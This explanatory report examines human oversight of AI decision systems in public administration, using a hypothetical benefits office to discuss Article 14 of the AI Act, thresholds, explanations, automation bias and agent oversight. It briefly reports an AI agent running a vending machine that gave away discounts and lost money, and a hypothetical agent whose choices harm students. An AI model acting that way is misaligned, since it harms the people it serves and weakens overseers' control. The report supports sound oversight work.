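The absence of a flag is also an output, so the benefits office reviews only some of the system's outputs, even though an official opens every flagged claim. If the system flags 2,000 of the 20,000 claims in a year, no one looks at its results for the other 18,000. Reviewing the flags can prevent wrongful suspensions, but it cannot show which irregular claims the system missed. Those mistakes matter to claimants too, since the city may later demand the money back.

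An official who reviews every flag can also miss unfairness. Suppose the system flags people who have recently moved house more readily than others with the same irregularities in their claims. The official may be right to confirm each flag, but the unequal treatment becomes visible only when someone compares the flagged claims with the unflagged ones.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged claims would help with both problems. If a fault affects one in 50 unflagged claims, a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of including at least one of those affected. However, the fault would affect about 360 claims in the year, and the sample would typically include only two of them. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover a fault, provided the reviewer recognises it, but it protects few of the people affected.

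The office could also select the cases that most need attention. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system gives a set of possible answers, calculated to include the correct one with a chosen probability. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For some tasks, this has produced more accurate decisions, but a person never sees the cases in which the system gives a single wrong answer. The benefits office could not suspend payments this way unless a law allowed solely automated decisions, but it could still use the method to choose which flags need a second reviewer.

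Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which uses data from many cases to prevent future harm. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, while a system designer watches for gradual changes in the system's performance (drift) and may eventually retrain it. They add compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Their example is a hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to demand retraining. The benefits office can similarly use complaints and appeals to find errors that its reviewers missed.

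Sterz and colleagues define the task more narrowly, treating monitoring a system's performance as an extra responsibility an overseer may have, separate from human oversight itself. The broader view fits the AI Act better, because under Article 14 overseers should be able to monitor the system for anomalies. It also suits a public body that buys its software. The office may be unable to retrain the system, but it can change its own claim form, take a group of claims out of the system or press the provider for a correction.

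The power to stop the system depends on all the other oversight work, since someone first has to notice a reason to use it. It also requires a workable way to hand the system's tasks over to people. If the benefits office has no one who can examine claims without the system, its manager will hesitate to switch it off, and the stop button could cease to be a real option.

### Judges as overseers

In *Judges-in-the-loop*, Banks (2026) concludes that overseeing decision-support systems in court is too much for judges alone, although a system's users seem a natural choice to oversee it because they know the work. She examines an arrangement in which judges would review each output and choose whether to follow it, and considers the professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases they bring to the task. She proposes another way of involving them.

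A judge's professional role is in tension with the task of oversight. A judge has to decide each case on its own facts, but overseeing the system also means checking whether it treats similar people alike across hundreds of cases, most of which other judges will hear. Judicial independence makes this harder, because one judge normally cannot tell another how to treat the same risk score. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, which describes a Dutch research project, raises the related concern that judges may use their discretion over the outputs so differently that litigants are treated unequally and the courts lose any consistency they hoped to gain from automation.

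Individual judges may also lack full control over a system that the court administration bought and configured. For this reason, *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) argues that dedicated bodies should oversee these systems, combining human review with human involvement in design. This would address the lack of control and of an overall view, but a judge would still need to examine the output in her own case because she has to give judgment.

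Benefits officials can face the same conflict, although they do not have judicial independence. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the system that ranks them. If the only remedy is to invite lower-ranked candidates, she cannot fully satisfy both duties. A benefits team leader who must reduce fraud losses faces a similar conflict when deciding whether to stop the software that finds fraud. The office can let officials review their own files, but it should give pattern monitoring and the power to stop the software to someone who has no target for reducing fraud losses.

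### When an agent takes many steps before anyone looks

All these points of intervention depend on having an output to examine. An AI agent pursues a goal by planning and carrying out a series of actions, such as searching records and sending messages, with little human involvement. Suppose the benefits office uses one to gather evidence. The agent writes to claimants, sets deadlines, compares records and gives the official a finished file that recommends suspension because the claimant did not reply. She may find nothing wrong with the recommendation, although the agent sent its letters to an old address several steps earlier.

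*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) illustrates this kind of failure with a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found drinks that the staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. Improved models and tools did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same set-up lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*. The failure was a series of actions rather than a single bad output. Gardhouse and colleagues find the AI Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

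*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither case review nor pattern monitoring is enough. Its example is a hypothetical agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings for her. Each refusal has a good reason, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students, who tend to ask at short notice. She would gain little from the agent if she approved every action herself, but if she looked only at the weekly figures, she would discover the problem after the students had lost their meetings.

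They therefore propose that part of the oversight should happen before the agent acts. The person responsible writes down the conditions under which it may work, which they call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, and for the evidence-gathering agent they might look like this:

- **Purposes:** complete each file promptly, without interrupting payment.
- **Limits of authority:** request documents and read tax records, but do not contact employers or suspend payments.
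- **Considerations:** illness, disability or difficulty with the language may explain a late reply.
- **Triggers for handing over to a person:** a claimant mentions a hospital stay, two letters go unanswered, or missed deadlines begin to cluster in one group.

The agent then works within these conditions, and the responsible person inspects its records afterwards and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues say that the conditions must be put into effect through the agent's training, limits inside its design, or outside barriers such as restricted access and automatic alarms. The most dependable barrier for the ban on suspending payments would be to give the agent no access to the payment system. No outside barrier can make the agent weigh a claimant's illness properly, so the office would have to look for such failures when it inspects the records.

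This arrangement also changes who should answer for a mistake. The official who received the finished file could not have known about the old address, so Sterz and colleagues would not hold her morally responsible for it. Baum and colleagues hold that the person who set the agenda must answer for what the agent did, even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. They acknowledge that written rules may give her an illusion of control. Their argument is philosophical, and only evidence can show how well busy officials can write and revise such rules. Rules written in advance also do not replace the individual decision that the GDPR may require before a payment stops.

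### A decision procedure for the benefits office

The office can settle its arrangements for the flagging system in five steps.

1. **Name the harms.** The most urgent is that a claimant loses her income by mistake. Another is that the system subjects one group to more scrutiny than others without good reason.
2. **Find the last point at which someone can prevent each harm.** For a wrongful suspension, this is after the flag and before payment stops, so an official reviews every flag. Unequal scrutiny has no such point in a single file, so an analyst compares flags across groups each month and arranges a random check of unflagged claims.
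3. **Give each person a task that people can do.** The official asks the claimant for an explanation and considers the answer before she decides. Software can recheck the sums.
4. **Test each post against the four conditions.** The manager takes a wrong flag from an old file and follows it through the process. She checks whether the official could open the evidence, would have the attention to read it, could keep the payment going, and would suffer for doing so.
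5. **Decide who can stop the system, and on what signal.** This could be a senior official with no savings target, who halts flagging if, for example, the number of flags doubles in a week without explanation.

If the office later adds an agent, it should set the agent's permissions and handover triggers before the first claim. If it cannot fill the reviewing post with someone who meets all four conditions, it should not use the system for suspension decisions until it can.

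## What an operator can and cannot read from an output

The official who reviews flags at the benefits office can reject wrong flags only if she knows what a flag means. Under Article 14, the provider should therefore enable overseers to interpret outputs correctly. In AESIA's example of a system for granting aid, staff should receive plain-language information on how accurate the system's predictions have been and how consistently it treats similar families. The accuracy figures matter because the same flag can be stronger evidence in one office than in another.

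### How often a flag is right

Suppose that 800 of the office's 20,000 claims are ineligible, a base rate of 4%. The system flags 75% of the ineligible claims and 10% of the eligible ones.

| | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 1,920 | 2,520 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 17,280 | 17,480 |
| Total | 800 | 19,200 | 20,000 |

Only 600 of the 2,520 flags, about 24%, are correct. Eligible claims outnumber ineligible ones 24 to 1, so even a modest error rate among eligible claims produces more flags than a high detection rate among ineligible ones. Officials open about ten flagged files on an average working day, and in two or three of them the claimant is ineligible.

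The flag is still useful, because a flagged claim has a 24% chance of being ineligible, compared with 4% for claims overall and about 1% for unflagged claims. That is a good reason to open the file, but about three-quarters of flagged claims are eligible, so the flag is a poor reason to stop someone's payment.

The provider's figures can mislead an official. "Detects 75% of ineligible claims" is easy to misread as "75% of flags are right". The provider could also truthfully say that the system classifies 89% of claims correctly, though a system that never flagged anything would score 96%. The official needs to know what share of flags turn out to be right in her own office. If the base rate fell to 2% and the system worked as before, that share would drop to 13%.

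### Who chooses the threshold

The system usually gives each claim a score and flags those that score at or above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the system find more ineligible claims but also wrongly flag more eligible ones. Raising it has the opposite effect. The figures below for the other two settings are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Ineligible claims flagged | Ineligible claims missed | Eligible claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
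|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 400 | 400 | 576 | 41% |
| Current | 600 | 200 | 1,920 | 24% |
| Lower | 720 | 80 | 4,800 | 13% |

Compared with the higher threshold, the current one finds 200 more ineligible claims but wrongly flags 1,344 more eligible ones, or about 7 for each extra ineligible claim found. The lower threshold would find another 120 ineligible claims, with 24 more wrong flags for each. The current threshold is therefore the best of the three only if the office considers a missed ineligible claim between about 7 and 24 times as bad as a wrong flag, and data cannot settle whether it should.

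*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating kidneys from deceased donors, gives a general formula for choosing a threshold. If a missed positive is β times as bad as a wrong positive, expected harm is lowest with a probability threshold of 1/(1 + β). An office that considers missing an ineligible claim nine times as bad as wrongly flagging an eligible one should therefore flag every claim with at least a 10% chance of being ineligible. A threshold of 50% implies that both errors are equally bad. Many systems use 50%, which *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls a convention without a clear principle. The same paper calls it curious that medical thresholds ignore a patient's age and other illnesses, which can change how much harm an error does. A benefits threshold has a similar weakness if it is the same for claimants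 with and without savings.

The harm a wrong flag does also depends on how the official responds to it. If she checks the file properly, she loses some time and the claimant perhaps gets a worrying letter. If she suspends payment whenever she sees a flag, a wrong one can leave the claimant unable to pay the rent. A manager who sets a low threshold because "an official will check" is relying on a quality of review that the office may never have measured.

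Besides thresholds based on costs, *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) describes thresholds that guarantee a minimum detection rate and thresholds that match the number of flagged cases to what staff can handle. Under the last method, the benefits office might raise its threshold because two officials have left, and more ineligible claims would then pass unexamined for a reason unrelated to the claimants.

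The official reviewing the flags controls none of this. She can reject any of the 1,920 wrong flags, but she never sees the 200 missed claims. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, likewise argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reviewers see, however competent they are. It recommends that providers and deployers record who justifies the assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. The benefits office's record should include the threshold, who approved it and why.

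### Reading a risk score

Some systems show the official the score itself. She has to know whether a score of 30 is a rank or a probability. If it is a probability, she also has to know whether it is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the claims with that score are ineligible.

A score can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for a particular group. Suppose 1,000 claims have a score of 30% and 300 of them are ineligible, so the score is correct overall. If 200 of these claimants have irregular earnings and only 20 of those 200 are ineligible, the true figure is 10% for that group and 35% for the other 800. The official would be too suspicious of people with irregular earnings, and she couldn't tell this from her screen. The formula for choosing a threshold also fails here, because it assumes that the probabilities are correct.

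The operator also needs to know what the score predicts, which may differ from what she cares about. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied a US tool that gave reported families a score from 1 to 20. Social workers wanted to know which children were in danger, but the tool predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, which is easier to find in the records. Removal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for danger, and it partly reflects the authorities' own past decisions.

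The workers still used the score well. In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, some teams could consult the tool when deciding which families to investigate, and hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower in this group than in the control group. These teams did not carry out more investigations, either overall or of children with high scores. They knew the score came from past child welfare records, and their notes suggest they paid more attention to what it left out, such as recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. A benefits official could add to a score in the same way, but only if she knows which information went into it and has other information of her own.

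An operator's own knowledge is most valuable when a case is unlike those the provider used to train the system. A claimant might live on an allowance that did not exist when the provider collected its data. The system will usually still produce a score, and that score looks like any other. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns against assuming that systems will pass such cases to a person. Many systems cannot reliably detect when a case is beyond their abilities, and those that detect high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the case on.

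The *TechDispatch* recommends confidence scores to help operators judge an output's reliability. They are useful, but if a system gets an unusual claim wrong, its confidence score may be wrong too. The provider should therefore list the kinds of claim that were rare or absent in its data, so that the official can recognise them from the file.

### Categories and biometric matches

A category such as "high risk" gives the official less information than a score does. If the boundary is at 60, a claim scoring 61 receives the same label as one scoring 95 and a different label from one scoring 59. The official cannot tell a borderline case from an extreme one unless the system also shows the score. The label's wording can also mislead. If the system learned from all ineligible claims but uses the label "fraud risk", many of the claimants it flags will have made an honest mistake on a form.

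Some categories also combine a prediction with a decision about resources. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used a system that sorted jobseekers into three groups using data such as age, education and work history, and the group determined how much support they received. According to the European Union's *TechDispatch*, the way the system presented its outputs made it hard for advisers to judge whether a category was accurate or relevant for a particular person. An adviser needs to know where the boundary between groups lies and what support the jobseeker will lose if placed in a group that gets less.

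How much an operator can infer from a biometric match depends heavily on how many people the software searched. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. When it compares a traveller with the photo in the passport she presents, the risk of a false match is tiny. When police search a database of 100,000 people for a burglar who is not in it, the search will produce one false match on average.

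A similarity score of 92% means that two images are alike by the software's measure, not that there is a 92% chance they show the same person. The officer who compares the two faces will probably see the resemblance as well, because the software picked that person out of 100,000 for looking like the burglar. A second reviewer comparing the same pictures faces the same difficulty. Evidence unrelated to the face, such as proof that the man was at work that evening, is a much better check on whether the match is right.

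### Outcomes the office never learns

An official could learn to read outputs better if she found out which of her decisions were wrong, but she rarely does. If she rejects a flag and payment continues, the office may never look at the claim again. If she suspends payment and the claimant does not appeal, the office may record the claim as ineligible.

Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. In the standard example, bail, a court can see whether the people it released committed new offences, but not what the people it detained would have done if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem is common well beyond criminal justice. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy figures based only on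 observed outcomes may overstate performance where it matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

Suppose officials at the benefits office suspend 900 payments in a year, 600 correctly and 300 by mistake, and only 30 of the wronged claimants win an appeal. If the office treats every other suspension as correct, it will record 870 correct decisions out of 900, or 97%, when the true figure is 67%. If the provider then retrains the system on these records, it will use 270 eligible claims as examples of ineligible ones.

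Statistical methods can correct for some of the missing outcomes, but they depend on assumptions about how officials chose their cases. A benefits office has a better remedy than a court because it can still find out whether a claimant was entitled to a past payment, while a court cannot establish what a detained person would have done if released. The office can extend its random check of unflagged claims to suspended and cleared ones, and give officials the results. Until it does, an experienced official's belief that "the flags are usually right" may be based mainly on cases where people did not appeal.

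### What explanation tools show

Many systems come with a tool that explains individual outputs. The most common kind shows how much each piece of information raised or lowered the score. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) gives an example from lending that uses a method called SHAP. The average score for "good credit" was 0.7. One applicant scored 0.32, and the tool showed how much each of the applicant's details contributed to the difference.

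SHAP is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Suppose an average claim has a score of 10. An income mismatch alone would raise it to 40, a recent house move alone would raise it to 20, and both together would raise it to 70. The mismatch adds 30 points if counted first and 50 if counted after the move, so its contribution is the average, 40. The move adds 10 points if counted first and 30 if counted second, so its contribution is 20. The two contributions add up to the 60-point difference between 10 and 70. With more pieces of information, SHAP averages over every possible order or, more often, estimates that average.

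If the official sees "income mismatch: +40", she knows where to start looking, but not whether the tax record behind the mismatch belongs to this claimant. If it belongs to someone with a similar name, the flag is wrong even though the explanation describes the calculation correctly. She also cannot learn from the explanation whether a house move should count against anyone.

A score can also have more than one correct explanation. To work out what a piece of information contributed, the tool leaves it out and substitutes something else, such as zero, the average value or values from similar cases. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) compared eight such methods and found that they can rank the reasons for the same score differently. An official should ask which method her system uses before she copies its top reason into a decision letter.

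AESIA recommends another type, the counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to be different for the result to change. An example is "The system would not have flagged this claim if the declared income had been €400 higher." A claimant can understand and dispute this more easily, but it has the same limit, because it describes how the system responds to its data and cannot show whether the data are true.

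### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Recent experiments mostly find that explanations make people more confident in AI advice, or more willing to follow it, without helping them notice when it is wrong. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested the setting closest to the benefits office. They had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, carry out 3,735 case reviews with one of eight kinds of explanation or with none. None of the eight reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly half. The analysts' accuracy depended far more on how wrong the system's score was, and the explanations did not protect them from bad scores.

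Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured the effect of explanations separately for correct and wrong AI advice. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice, from 69.9% of the time to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference too small to be meaningful.

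Accuracy improved in this experiment only because the advice was usually right. In the benefits office, 76% of flags are wrong. If explanations led officials to follow both correct and incorrect flags more often, the officials would suspend more payments by mistake.

In the same experiment, some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photos and its specifications. When the two agreed, people overrode wrong advice only 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when they could not see the assessments. Yet the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An official who sees three reasons for a flag should check whether all three come from the same tax record.

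Fluent explanations do not solve the problem of judging whether an output is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict someone's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw a written explanation from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in a neutral or a more persuasive style. Accuracy did not change in any group. People with neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only the prediction, and a further analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

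*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an important exception. In the study, 80 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and were shown AI answers that were right 60% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer rejected it and found the right one in 27.5% of cases, while those who also saw an AI-written explanation did so in 47.5%. Overall, people who saw explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer and 60% for the AI alone.

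In the same researchers' tests with visual puzzles, explanations brought no such benefit. In one, 27 people gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then saw an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. After the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, but they felt more confident. The groups were small, with only 20 people for each type of help in the law school test, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

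The difference probably arises because a reader can check an argument about a logic question line by line against the question itself, but has nothing similar to check a used car's price against. The benefits office could apply this by linking each reason for a flag to the document behind it. An official who sees only "Income mismatch: +40" has to trust the calculation, but with a link to the tax record she can see that the date of birth is wrong.

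*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also cites mixed evidence. Explanations reduced excessive reliance on AI in some studies, but in others they increased reliance whether or not the AI was correct. Some people may barely look at the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that the researchers wrongly assumed participants would read every explanation in detail.

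The type of error also matters. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people reported illegal online content with AI help. Their accuracy fell most when the AI made a near miss and least when its error was out of scope. At the benefits office, a flag based on a plausible but outdated income figure is probably more dangerous than one based on an income of ten million euros.

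An explanation can count as one of the interpretation tools that Article 14 mentions, but supplying one does not show that officials will catch more errors. The office should ask the provider for results from a test in which some outputs were wrong.

### What a generated summary leaves out

An official may not realise that a well-written summary needs interpreting, as a risk score obviously does. Suppose a language model condenses a claimant's 40-page file into one page. If the summary gives the wrong income, the official may notice that it conflicts with something else she knows. If it reports a missed appointment but leaves out the hospital letter on page 31, the remaining text is accurate and reads smoothly, and nothing in it shows that the letter exists.

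Source references let an official check each statement in an output against its source. They help much less with omissions, because a missing statement has no reference. To find an omission, someone has to read the file, or at least the parts that could change the decision.

The British Home Office has tested a language model that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that in pilots between May and October 2024, officials with a summary reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. Specialists had checked every summary beforehand and removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete. The summaries did not show where in the transcript the information came from, and some officials said this limited the time they saved.

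In a sample of cases, the Home Office found that decisions were of similar quality in both groups, and none of the officials it interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This evidence is limited because the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be faulty, so the pilots could not show whether an ordinary official would have noticed the faults. Officials also cannot easily judge how facts they never saw would have affected their decisions. In the survey, which had only 26 responses, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information.

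The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, objects that any summary must leave things out, and that outsiders don't know how the faulty 9% were spread across nationalities, languages and complex cases. The second point is especially important for oversight, because if the faults were concentrated among people who had told a complicated story through an interpreter, an average of 9% would greatly understate the risk to them. The Home Office acknowledges that its pilots were too small to test fully for differences between groups.

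The tool went into regular use in April 2026. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the responsible minister, states that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, and that regular quality checks cover whether they considered every document. When he answered, the department was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool and collect feedback on it.

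If officials follow the minister's rule, the summary is a guide to a file they will read anyway, and an omission does little harm. But the tool is meant to save time, and the more time an official saves by not reading the transcript closely, the more she depends on the summary being complete. The pilots used 2024 technology, and newer models may well leave out less. The official would still be unable to detect an omission from the summary alone, and she would have less reason to expect one.

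In the benefits office, a summary is safest when the official uses it to navigate the file. Before she stops a payment, she should open the claimant's own statement, any medical letters and the record that triggered the flag, whether or not the summary mentions them.

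## How officials respond to automated advice

An official who opens the tax record behind a flag may see that it carries another person's date of birth, but she still has to decide to reject the flag. Studies disagree about what people do in that position. Research on pilots and medical staff has found automation bias, in which people follow a system even when other evidence contradicts it. Other experiments have found algorithm aversion, in which people reject automated advice even when they would do better to follow it. A third possible response is selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits what they already believe.

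### Fair and unfair advice in hiring and lending

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human reviewers stop an AI system from discriminating (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

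In an earlier round, 528 members of the public had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and had decided how much of a loan to repay when nobody could force them to. Professionals earned more money if they picked someone who had added quickly or repaid more of the loan.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades from one of two kinds of AI system. The "fair" kind ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" kind used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those who saw the generic system's grades that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

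The professionals followed both kinds of system about equally, but neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the system, whichever kind they had. The researchers conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, though they may have overestimated how good the advice was because they had no separate data for testing their models.

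The Commission has summarised this result in two ways that are both true but sound contradictory. According to EU Policy Lab (2024), the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasises that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. A reader of only the later summary could easily think that the overseers did whatever the unfair system recommended.

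Even this weak influence changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans over otherwise similar men and Italians. The fair system removed the bias against men but not the bias against Italians. With the generic system, the professionals discriminated against women instead of men, and still against Italians. Neither system changed how much the professionals' own stated preferences influenced their decisions, so those decisions reflected their own prejudices as well as some of the system's bias.

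The most useful finding for the benefits office is that the warning had little effect. If the office learns that its system too often flags people who have recently moved house, and mentions this in a training course, it should not assume that officials will discount those flags by the right amount, or at all.

The experiment only partly resembles work in a benefits office. The participants worked in the private sector, the average payment was about €6 in human resources and €4 in banking, and no one's livelihood was at stake. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Civil servants' legal duty to treat people equally might make them more careful, but they also know what their employer wants, and that might influence them in the same way.

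### Dutch civil servants and a conflicting score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked Dutch participants to act as a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. Each teacher had a written assessment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that human consultants had produced them. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

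The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the assessment. The researchers counted how many chose to dismiss the teacher with the lowest score.

| When and who | Followed an algorithm's score | Followed human experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020, 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020, 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
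| February 2021, 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences among members of the public could easily be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the human experts. So none of the three studies found a general tendency to obey algorithms.

This is encouraging for human oversight, but the test was easy. The written assessment appeared beside the score in the same table, so participants could hardly miss it. At the benefits office, the evidence against a flag may be a hospital letter deep in the claimant's file. Automation bias also includes failing to look for such evidence, which the Dutch studies could not test because they gave participants nothing to look for. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also compared the algorithm with human experts, so a person who trusted both too much would not have counted as biased.

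The civil servants answered only weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a self-learning system, with nationality as one of its criteria, to select benefit applications for officials to check by hand. The authority wrongly accused families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and demanded repayments that ran to tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory, so human review had failed in the setting that concerns the benefits office.

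When asked in the survey for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of the civil servants named the scandal. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the human experts, which is not a significant difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore think the civil servants' caution was a reaction to the scandal, but they could not tell how long the caution would last.

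### Advice that fits what people already believe

In the second and third Dutch studies, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc sometimes gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, to test whether prejudice would make people more willing to accept the score. In the second study, 12.3% of participants of Dutch descent followed the score when it counted against El Amrani, compared with 8.6% when the teacher had a typical Dutch name. They present this difference as evidence of the effect, which they call selective adherence.

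The evidence is weak, especially for algorithms. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction. Most of it came from participants who thought that human experts had produced the score: 12.9% of them followed the score against El Amrani and 6.2% against a teacher with a Dutch name. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The study was too small to show whether the two kinds of advice differ in this way, but it gives little support to the fear that officials use an algorithm as cover for prejudice.

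The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to follow the low score against El Amrani (5.0%) than against a teacher with a Dutch name (8.3%). They may have wanted to appear fair in a survey that came through a panel linked to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it more likely that the scandal had made the civil servants alert to discrimination.

Court records give more reason for concern because they show judges deciding real cases. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, where a 2011 reform required judges to consider risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Judges were more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar score. Releases rose immediately after the reform, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years.

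In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment. Adding an explanation did not affect their trust.

An officer's professional judgment differs from a stereotype, and it can be sensible to feel more confident when a second source agrees. Selten and colleagues see an advantage in this behaviour, because officers who do not blindly trust a system can correct its mistakes. They also see a serious limit, because a fair system will not correct officers who follow its advice only when they already agree with it.

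Suppose an official at the benefits office believes that self-employed people hide income. She may confirm the system's flags on them after a glance but examine its flags on pensioners carefully. She would then be most likely to miss the system's errors about self-employed people, and she would feel that she and the system had independently reached the same conclusion.

### Effort, training and familiarity

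Participants in the Dutch school study could disagree with the score without extra work. In a randomised experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants labelled data using suggestions from an AI system, some of which were wrong. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. These participants were not officials, but the finding is relevant to any office where accepting a flag takes one click and rejecting it requires written reasons.

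Few newer experiments involve people in public service. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with a similar sample of the general public. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and had a more accurate view of what AI can do. The study attributes the lower risk to training in decision-making, and in AI specifically. Training may well have helped, but the academy also selects its cadets, so the comparison cannot show how much. The study also found that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce algorithm aversion. A course that teaches benefits officials to distrust automated flags could therefore make them reject correct ones.

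The older experiments may underestimate how far officials defer today. The Dutch school studies took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and only 21% of the members of the public who saw an algorithm's score knew that public bodies used such systems. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that automation bias is well documented in aviation and healthcare because people there work with reliable automation every day. They expect deference to increase as officials gain experience with systems that perform well. Their participants made one decision about three teachers, whereas an official at the benefits office who does the work alone opens about 2,500 flagged files a year.

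### Spain: a risk score that officers could only raise

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate how likely a man who has attacked his partner or former partner is to do so again. When a woman reports an assault, an officer works through a form with her and marks risk factors as present or absent. A fairly simple formula adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of several risk levels. The level affects how much protection she receives, from an occasional discreet check to a guard on her house.

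Officers using Spain's VioGén system left the automatic risk level unchanged in 95% of cases. This is probably the best-known figure on human oversight in European public administration. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) attributes it to a study from 2014. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, identifies the study as Zurita Bayona's. The interior ministry never gave Eticas the data it asked for, so the audit repeats the figure without confirming it. Later writers often attribute the figure to Eticas, as Sanz Gallardo does in *AI that suggests solutions* (2026).

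*Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a *New York Times* article republished by *The Star*, reports that a 2024 investigation by the *Times* found that police accepted the scores about 95% of the time. The article does not give the period or the number of cases, but the finding suggests that little had changed in ten years.

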